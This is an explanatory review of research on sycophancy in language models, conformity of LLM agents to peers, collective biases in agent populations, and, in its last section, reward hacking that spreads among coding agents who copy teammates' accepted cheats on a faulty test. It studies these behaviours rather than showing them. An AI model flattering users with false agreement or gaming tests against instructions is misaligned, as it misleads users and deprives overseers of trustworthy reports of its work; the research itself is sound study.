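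Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, a standard reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 5, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.9, so the model agrees about 65% of the time. If raters prefer the correction in 60% of comparisons, training cuts agreement to about 3%. Training therefore amplifies a mild preference among raters, whether they favor agreement or correction.

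Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

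This explains a pattern that researchers had noticed earlier. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) credits Perez and colleagues with first describing sycophancy, in 2022, as a systematic result of training on human approval. Early tests found that sycophancy could increase with model size and with more of this training (*Institutional AI*, 2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic.

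### Raters, judges and user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved from undeserved agreement with a user's claims. It first examines three collections of human ratings. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

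| Ratings | Gap, all claims | Gap, false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (public users) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, raters preferred agreement only slightly, and they often preferred it most where it was appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. The large gap for false claims in Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. But the three collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect.

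AI judges can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with instructions emphasising a value and others with instructions favouring its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, and the second 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, but the researchers had selected values likely to produce this difference, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

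A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of a different person made little difference.

### Approval without a stake in it

A sycophantic model resembles Bernheim's conformists because the prospect of approval changes its answers. The 14 models also agreed more with less tolerant users. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately an average of 34.2% of the time when users signalled that they were closed to disagreement, and 14.0% when users seemed open to it.

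But a member of the rowing club conforms to gain esteem now, and would train as they liked if nobody were watching. A model typically receives no reward when it answers a user after training. Approval during training has already changed which answers it tends to give, so it may keep agreeing even if nobody rates the answer. Raters also reward the answer itself, whereas the club cares about the taste that an act reveals. Finally, conformity leads the club to one standard for everyone, while a sycophantic model may tell two users opposite things.

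Bernheim and Exley's *Understanding conformity* distinguishes two kinds of theory. In the first, people conform because of their beliefs, and their preferences stay fixed. In the second, social influence changes their preferences. Training a model on approval is closer to the second. *Institutional AI* goes further and describes approval-seeking as an objective that models learn. High rates of agreement can't establish that a model seeks approval, because a habit of agreeing would produce them too. A better test would be to convince the model that nobody will see or rate its answer. It should then agree less often if it was seeking approval, and as often as before if it only had a habit of agreeing.

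### What users prefer

Users have liked agreement more in experiments than in most of the rating data. In a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, 11 models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Jason Lee, 2026) puts the human rate at 39% and the models' average 49 percentage points higher. In the study's experiments with 2,405 people, participants felt surer that they were right and less willing to apologise after one conversation with a sycophantic model, yet they trusted that model more and were keener to use it again.

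Users who choose a chatbot that agrees with them may learn less from it. In an experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, which Lee describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot on its default settings. People liked the agreeing chatbot more and wanted to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

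These findings may differ from the rating data because people in the experiments discussed their own conflicts, while the ratings cover all kinds of questions. A company that trains for repeat use could therefore reward more agreement than one that relies on independent raters.

### Whether training has reduced it

Training on approval does not inevitably produce sycophancy. Without a profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. But the researchers compared different finished models rather than the same model before and after a change in training, so the range can't show which methods helped. A low rate in one setting also doesn't guarantee a low rate in others. Adding a matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in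 GPT-4o Mini.

Instructions can help without new training. Lee reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which a model gave 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions when told not to simply agree.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead, by subtracting just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at the original 20%. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in a full training run. The method requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false claims, and it would not remove any sycophancy already in the original model.

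## Language-model agents under peer pressure

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others was the same length, a question with an obvious answer. Each participant sat with seven to nine of Asch's helpers, who answered first and on certain trials all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the helpers on about 32% of these trials. When one helper gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

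Asch's participants could have conformed because they took the others' answers as evidence or because they did not want to stand out, the two reasons Deutsch and Gerard distinguished. If the answers were anonymous, only the first reason would still apply.

### The standard test

Researchers test language models in much the same way. The model first answers a question alone. The researchers then tell it in a prompt that several peers agree on a different answer, and the model answers again. The peers are usually only text that the researchers wrote. This gives the researchers good control over what the model sees, but it doesn't show how often real agents would put the model in that position.

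In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) used an early test of peer pressure called BenchForm to give 11 models 3,299 questions, most of which required some reasoning. When six peers gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 24.4% of the answers it had got right alone. The rate was 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B and 95.3% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9% if the peers had been right in earlier rounds. Distrust could also lead to errors. When peers who had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the right answer, GPT-4o abandoned 26.6% of the answers it had got right alone.

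In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied how often a model's peers had agreed with it in the past. Peers caused the models to switch from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong answers to right ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers produced the most accurate models, but peers then reduced accuracy by more than they had before training.

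### When yielding is rational

A model that gives up a right answer may still have reasoned well, because it doesn't know that the researchers scripted its peers to be wrong. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and three equally accurate peers, answering independently, all choose the other answer. The agent's own judgement favours its answer by 7 to 3, and each peer's judgement favours the other answer by 7 to 3. The combined odds are (7/3)³ ÷ (7/3), or about 5.4 to 1, in the peers' favour. The peers are right in about 84% of such cases, so the agent should switch.

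If the peers are copies of one model that always answer alike, they count as a single peer and the odds are even. In a simple model of intermediate cases, the three peers share one judgement with probability *c* and otherwise judge independently, so the correlation between their errors is *c*.

| Correlation between the peers' errors | Chance that the three peers are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
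| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 matters, because it doubles the chance that all three peers are wrong together, from 2.7% to 5.4%.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

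Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the formula is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ 4.13). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

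In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), three models from different companies counted as only 1.03 independent voters when they made calls on the same stocks. This is an extreme case, since nearly all their shared calls were to buy. A majority can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

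An agent should therefore often yield to several independent peers, but give much less weight to agreement among similar models. It should also yield less when it has good reason to be more confident than usual in its answer.

### Keeping right answers and accepting corrections

A model that never changes its answer will pass any test in which the peers are always wrong, but it will also ignore every correction. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) therefore measures both resistance (how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers agree on a wrong one) and receptivity (how often a model that was wrong accepts the right answer from its peers).

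The study covered 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and used three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, GPQA has multiple-choice questions on difficult science, and SimpleQA has factual questions with no answer options. The table gives the percentage of right answers that models changed to match four peers who all gave the same wrong answer.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
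|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 83.7 | 97.6 | 65.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.0 | 93.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.7 | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.1 | 21.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.4 | 23.9 | 43.8 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8 | 10.1 | 63.0 |
| Average of all 23 | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |

Within this range, a model's size did not predict how much it conformed. On the two multiple-choice sets, more accurate models conformed less. Yi-1.5 conformed least on both sets but gave up most of its right answers on SimpleQA, where a model can do little to check a fact it remembers.

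Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no good reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

How peers phrased their answers also mattered. On MMLU, models yielded less often to peers who claimed to be absolutely certain (18.6% on average) than to peers who simply stated the answer (22.8%). Adding that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation" raised the average to 24.9%, though only 14 of the 23 models yielded more often. This addition gives no real reason to accept the answer, so a model that yields to it is making a mistake.

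### Why the remedies trade one for the other

Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies, four of them from earlier studies. The table shows by how many percentage points each remedy raised or lowered the two measures.

| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Focus on the question, not the peers' framing | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
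| Act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first five remedies make the model answer at once, so it can use only its earlier judgement and the peers' answer, and right and wrong peers look the same in the prompt. Telling it to rely more on itself makes it reject both. On each set of questions, the averages for these remedies and for no remedy lie close to one downward-sloping line. The line is fitted to only six points, with one wording per remedy, but the slope was also negative within at least 22 of the 23 models on every set.

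Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model and four independent peers are each right 75% of the time. On 0.3% of questions, the model will be right and all four peers wrong, and on 7.9%, the model will be wrong and all four peers right. With the MMLU figures above, telling the model to reconsider would save about 0.02 right answers per 100 questions and lose 1.2. The instruction makes more sense if someone may have deliberately planted peers that give wrong answers.

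Step-by-step reasoning can improve both measures because it may produce new evidence. On MMLU subjects where the answer can be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. It made almost no difference on subjects that depend on recall. GPQA answers can also be worked out, but these models got only 37% of the questions right when answering alone, so their reasoning was often a poor guide. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, so the finding still needs a test on new questions, although an independent rater who knew only their criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

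Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing unanimous peers with a mixed group of six, in which three gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones. When the peers were unanimously wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% with the mixed group. When the peers were unanimously right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%. But the right answer already had the most support in the mixed group, so switching to unanimously right peers was a smaller change than switching to unanimously wrong ones. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, right peers corrected 59% of wrong MMLU answers, while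 wrong peers overturned 23% of right ones.

### Peers from one's own group

People conform more to their own group than to other groups. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in which conformity to an obviously wrong answer was 58% when the answer came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

Soffer and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 open models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Seven peers agreed on a wrong answer. The prompt labelled the model and its peers by arbitrary colour group, as AI or human, or by model family. Without these labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

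| Label | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Compared with unlabelled peers, the rise for the model's own family and the fall for human peers were not statistically significant, but the other four differences were. This kind of favouritism is weaker in models than in people, but it affects what a model accepts as true as well as how it shares points.

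The models gave more weight to agreement within their own model family than to agreement among outsiders. They should have given it less, because models from one family share more mistakes. Colour produced the largest gap, even though it carries no information about accuracy.

A correct ally also reduced conformity less than in Asch's experiment. If the ally came from the same group as the wrong majority, conformity hardly changed. If the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4%. With the groups reversed, it fell to 5.2%. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, a dissenter with no group label lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%, but that dissenter faced only three wrong peers.

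When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Across the three kinds of label, conformity averaged 8.1% with peers from the model's own group and 5.6% with peers from the other group, and neither figure differed significantly from 6.7%. Colour still had a small effect. An ally from the model's own group now reduced conformity to 3.9% when the wrong majority came from the other group. The majorities were always wrong, so these results don't show whether reasoning also made the models more willing to accept a correct answer from outsiders.

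### Yielding to fit in

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no right answer, which was whether a group should display a banana or an apple. The prompt told the model which fruit it preferred and that its peers preferred the other. Four of six models sided with their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Making the ballot public hardly changed GPT-5.1's votes, but it sided with its peers much more often when the prompt added that its vote would count in its performance review.

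The difference between public and secret ballots is what we would expect if the agents yielded to fit in, because their peers know just as much about the fruit when the ballot is secret. But it doesn't establish that the models wanted acceptance. They may have learned from human text how people vote when others are watching, or taken the mention of a review as a hint about the expected answer. They also gave up very little by yielding, since the prompt had invented their preference.

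*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it tended to choose. Next, it chose a word from a list, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

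When ten participants gave a word that the model had already used on its own, the share of its answers matching that word rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. It averaged 30 points for an unused word close in meaning to the model's favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning.

Several words can fit such a sentence, so it may be reasonable to let other people's choices settle a close call. Unlike Asch's participants, the models did not accept an answer that was plainly wrong. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model far from its first answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

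### Agreement that nobody privately shares

Groups of people sometimes agree on a plan that most members privately doubt, because each believes the others support it. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested for something similar in groups of four copies of a model. In one of its 480 scenarios, a bank must decide how to handle an unusual $5 million transfer. The right choice is to send it for further review. Each agent first decides alone. It then reads comments that hint at support for a wrong choice, here approving the transfer, but don't report any votes. It decides again and guesses what the group privately thinks. Finally, it sees the others' private decisions and decides once more.

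| Model | Right alone | Right after comments | Right after seeing private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

All nine models in the study did worse after reading the comments. In 47.3% of scenarios with Qwen 2.5 7B, at least three of the four agents were right alone, but at most one was right after reading them. Neutral comments did much less harm to most models.

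The agents also misjudged the group's private view. Depending on the model, their guesses differed from the other agents' actual majority 56 to 77% of the time. It is less clear that these false beliefs caused the bad decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged the group most often but lost only 16 points of accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 7B misjudged it least often and lost 48. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so an agent that took them as honest signs of its peers' views would have guessed wrong even if it reasoned well.

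Seeing the private decisions restored most models' accuracy. This corrected the agents' beliefs about the group and also gave them three more answers to the question, most of them right, so either effect could explain the improvement. Sheshanarayana and colleagues recommend recording what each agent decides before any discussion, which preserves evidence that the discussion might hide. However, four matching decisions by copies of one model are still much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

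## What groups of agents do that no single agent does

Unlike the scripted peers in most tests of conformity, real agents see and respond to one another's answers, so a small tendency can reinforce itself. The population may then settle into a collective state, a stable pattern such as consensus or two hostile camps, that testing one agent alone would not reveal.

### Agreeing on a name

In the simplest case, the agents are not divided into groups and no choice is correct. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 language-model agents play a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings, but the prompt did not tell them that they belonged to a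 population. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

Choosing the most common letter is rational in this game. If a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, choosing a letter that a share *p* of partners use earns 150*p* − 50 points on average, which is highest for the most common letter. Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though all ten would work equally well and so should win about equally often. The favourites differed between models.

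Agents' individual preferences partly explain which letters populations settle on. When agents chose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start and the population settled on A. But when they chose from ten letters that did not include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no measurable preference in their first choices, and their populations still favoured certain letters.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, such as M and Q. Agents treated the letters alike in their first two meetings but not in their third. After one history of two failed meetings, they chose M 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped in that history, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A test of a new agent would miss this difference, which appears only when the agent has past meetings to remember.

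Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories. This let them simulate very large populations without running the models again. In populations of 24, interaction strengthened an individual preference for "Mexican" over "American", created a preference for "African" over "White" where single agents had none, and reversed an individual preference for "straight" over "gay". When the words were "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

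Group size also mattered. As GPT-4o populations grew, the share of runs in which "African" won rose from 63% to 100%. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and the agents' slight bias toward one word decides it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would have missed it.

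None of these agents made a mistake, since they earn the same whichever word they all use. Settling on "African" in a matching game also doesn't express a view about Africans. The experiments show how a population can acquire a bias that its members lack at the start, but they don't show that the population would treat anyone unfairly.

Barrie and Törnberg directed their objection about leaked training data at this kind of experiment, and called it trivial that a model repeats a word in later rounds. The naming-game researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this overlooks the collective bias. This is a good answer, because remembering the naming game from training data might explain why a model's populations converge, but not why they favour one letter when its single agents do not.

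Ashery and colleagues found that a large enough committed minority, whose members never change their choice, can overturn an established convention. A convention that the population tends to favour anyway is harder to overturn.

### Majorities that outlast the agents' own leaning

The naming game rewards agents for matching. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents for opinions, with no reward for matching. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposed positions, from "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels" to "cats" versus "dogs". A population usually had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and chose which of the two positions to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous opinion.

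The researchers described the state of the population with one number, *m*, which is the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the population is evenly split. For nearly all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed the rule

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority. If β is 0, agents choose at random, and the larger it is, the more closely they follow the others. The number *h* measures the agents' own leaning. It is positive if they lean towards A and negative if they lean towards B.

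Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, so the agents lean towards A.

| Share now supporting A | *m* | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.9 | 6% |
| 25% | −0.5 | 23% |
| 50% | 0 | 69% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 94% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 99% |

If the population starts evenly split, agents choose A 69% of the time. Support for A then grows until nearly everyone supports it. If only 25% support A at the start, agents choose it 23% of the time, and support shrinks until it steadies at about 6%, where as many agents join A as leave it. The same agents can therefore end up almost unanimous on either side, depending on whether A starts with more or less than about 28% support.

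A strong enough leaning prevents this. A population is steady when *m* = tanh(β(m + h)). As *h* grows, the steady state with a majority for B disappears when the right-hand side changes exactly as fast as *m*, which means β(1 − m²) = 1. With β at 2, this gives *m* = −0.71, and the first equation then gives *h* = 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. A majority against the agents' own leaning can therefore persist only if *h* is below about 0.27. At that boundary, agents facing an even split would choose A about 74% of the time, so even a clear leaning toward A may not be enough to end a majority for B. If β is 1 or less, no majority can persist against the agents' leaning, however weak that leaning is.

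De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary by starting populations with 95% of the agents on the side they leaned against. The boundary correctly separated the opinion pairs on which populations stayed there from those on which they recovered. Populations were at risk of getting stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Gemma populations always returned to "renewable energy", for example, but could get stuck on either side of a dispute over gender self-identification. A committed minority can push a population at risk to the other side, where it may stay after the minority has gone.

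The shape of the rule held under five prompts and in groups of 20 to 500, although some opinion pairs crossed the boundary when the prompt changed. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was large in only one of three families. The researchers switched off or minimised reasoning wherever a model offered it. Since step-by-step reasoning often reduces conformity when a single model faces its peers, these figures may overstate the risk for agents that reason.

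In this study, "misalignment" means that a population supports the opposite of what its members lean towards. This isn't always an error, because many of the pairs are matters of taste or political dispute. But the resulting majority is not evidence for its position, because the agents are copies of one model and the majority may result entirely from where the population happened to start.

### From disagreement to hostile camps

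De Marzo's agents give every other agent the same weight. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026), agents learn whom to trust. These agents are simple mathematical learners rather than language models. Each has opinions on several yes-or-no issues and a level of trust in every other agent. When one agent hears another's opinion, it updates both its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

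A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a speaker is either always right (reliable) or always wrong (contrary). A listener is 80% sure that the answer to a question is yes and 70% sure that the speaker is reliable. The speaker says no.

1. The speaker could be reliable and the answer no, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Or the speaker could be contrary and the answer yes, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
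2. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the answer is yes falls from 80% to 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 63%.
3. The chance that the speaker is reliable falls from 70% to 0.14 ÷ 0.38 = 37%.
4. On a new question where the listener is undecided, a "no" from this speaker now makes the listener 63% sure that the answer is *yes*.

If the speaker had said yes instead, the listener's confidence in both the answer and the speaker would have risen to 90%. Agents therefore come to trust those who agree with them, which makes them more alike, and to distrust those who disagree, which drives them further apart.

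Caticha and colleagues derived a more general rule of this kind, which is optimal for one listener learning from one speaker who passes on the truth with occasional errors. When they ran it in populations of 400 agents with random starting opinions, the agents split into two camps. Members of each camp agreed with and trusted one another, and opposed and distrusted the other camp. Chance differences at the start determined which camp each agent joined.

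The rule stops being optimal in a population because it assumes the speaker is an independent source, when speakers are also learning from their listeners. Two agents may agree because one persuaded the other, and each then counts the agreement as evidence that the other is reliable.

The next version of the model adds group labels, which have played no part so far. Every agent gets one of two arbitrary labels and a built-in label bias. A biased agent adds a fixed amount *b* to its perceived agreement with anyone who shares its label and subtracts *b* for anyone who doesn't. If *b* is 0.5, an undecided listener treats a statement from its own group as though it were already 69% sure that the statement is right, and the same statement from the other group as though it were only 31% sure. Its trust in the insider rises and its trust in the outsider falls, although both said the same thing.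 Because the bias is put in by hand, the model can show how existing prejudice affects a population, but not where prejudice comes from.

Caticha and colleagues told the results apart by scoring every pair of agents on how similar their opinions were, how much they trusted each other and whether they shared a label. Each score runs from −1 to 1. They multiplied the scores two at a time and averaged each product over all pairs of agents, which gave three measures. For example, if agents fully trusted everyone with their own label and fully distrusted everyone else, the measure for trust and label would be 1. They then varied the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it, and found four collective states.

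| Collective state | When it appears | Opinion and trust | Trust and label | Opinion and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation without discrimination | Bias is weak or rare | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Discrimination with opposed opinions | Bias towards insiders is common | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Discrimination without opposed opinions | Bias towards insiders is strong, but many agents lack it | Positive | Positive | About 0 |
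| Frustration | Bias towards outsiders is common | About 0 | Negative | About 0 |

When every agent had a bias of 0.5, the two camps formed along the labels, and the measure of association between opinion and label reached about 0.60. When only half the agents were biased, but twice as strongly, it stayed near 0.03, even after a million interactions for every ordered pair. The unbiased half had formed camps that ignored the labels, so the biased agents heard agreement and disagreement from both groups, and they still trusted their own group more but did not share its opinions.

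In the frustrated state, no stable camps can form. Two purple agents may distrust each other while both trust the same teal agent, so there is no way to sort the three into friends and enemies.

The researchers also tested whether a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, updates its opinion and trust in a similar way. In one experiment, the model read historical records about an invented place and then a conclusion from an analyst with a known success rate. The researchers measured the analyst's influence by counting how many contrary records it took to reverse the model's answer. The model's opinion moved in the direction the rule predicts in 94.7% of 550 cases. In the other experiment, the model rated the soundness of another agent's judgement before and after that agent gave a new opinion. Its rating moved in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 cases.

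This is good evidence that one model makes roughly the individual updates that the theory assumes. But any reasonable learner should trust a source more after agreeing with it, so the match is not evidence for or against prejudice, and neither experiment used group labels. Nobody has tested whether populations of language models reach the four states. Caticha and colleagues also report that a simpler, unoptimised learning rule did not lead to discrimination, so the result depends on how agents learn.

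### Stereotypes in teams of agents

Two studies from 2025 looked directly for stereotypes in teams of language models. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had teams of four discuss multiple-choice questions from BBQ and two similar benchmarks. The neutral answer was always correct. It reports that communication can trigger up to 70% new bias, spread it to over 80% of agents and amplify it more than threefold.

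These figures are the highest from the worst conditions, and much of the effect comes from the instructions. In most conditions, the prompt instructed each agent to represent a social group and take its perspective. In the competitive version, it also instructed agents to argue for their own group's answer. The table shows the share of BBQ discussions among GPT-4.1 mini agents that ended without any stereotyped answer.

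| | No assigned group | Agents represent the groups in the question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Team told to cooperate | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Team told to debate | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Team told to compete | 86.5% | 26.7% |

Without assigned groups, cooperation did no harm except in the weaker models, from the Llama and Qwen families, which lost some accuracy. The measure also puts teams at a disadvantage, because a team fails if any of its four members gives a stereotyped answer. If four agents each avoided stereotypes 93.1% of the time and erred independently, about 25% of teams would fail even without talking. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the right baseline is lower than 25%, but Nguyen and colleagues don't provide one.

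In the other study, Guo and Xu first assigned jobs to numbered agents at random. In a later phase, an AI boss assigned the jobs based on past results, although all the agents were still equally likely to succeed. The study's index of role stereotyping averaged about 0.9 in that phase, compared with 0.7 under random assignment. This resembles the sorting in the hiring game.

However, the agents' beliefs concern individuals and their jobs, not groups, so they are not stereotypes in the sense used here. Guo and Xu also don't report what score chance alone would produce. Their index is the share of an agent's associations that fall into its most common category, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. If there are four categories and an agent has done four randomly assigned jobs, its most common category contains 53% of them on average, so an observer who only reported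 this record would score about 0.74. This score falls as agents do more jobs, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the 0.9 under a boss. But a boss who keeps giving people the same jobs also makes the associations true. A language model that judged the transcripts found stereotypes in 99 to 100% of runs for every model, but this result is informative only if the judge finds none in transcripts without stereotypes, which the study did not test.

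### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy another agent's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

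When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

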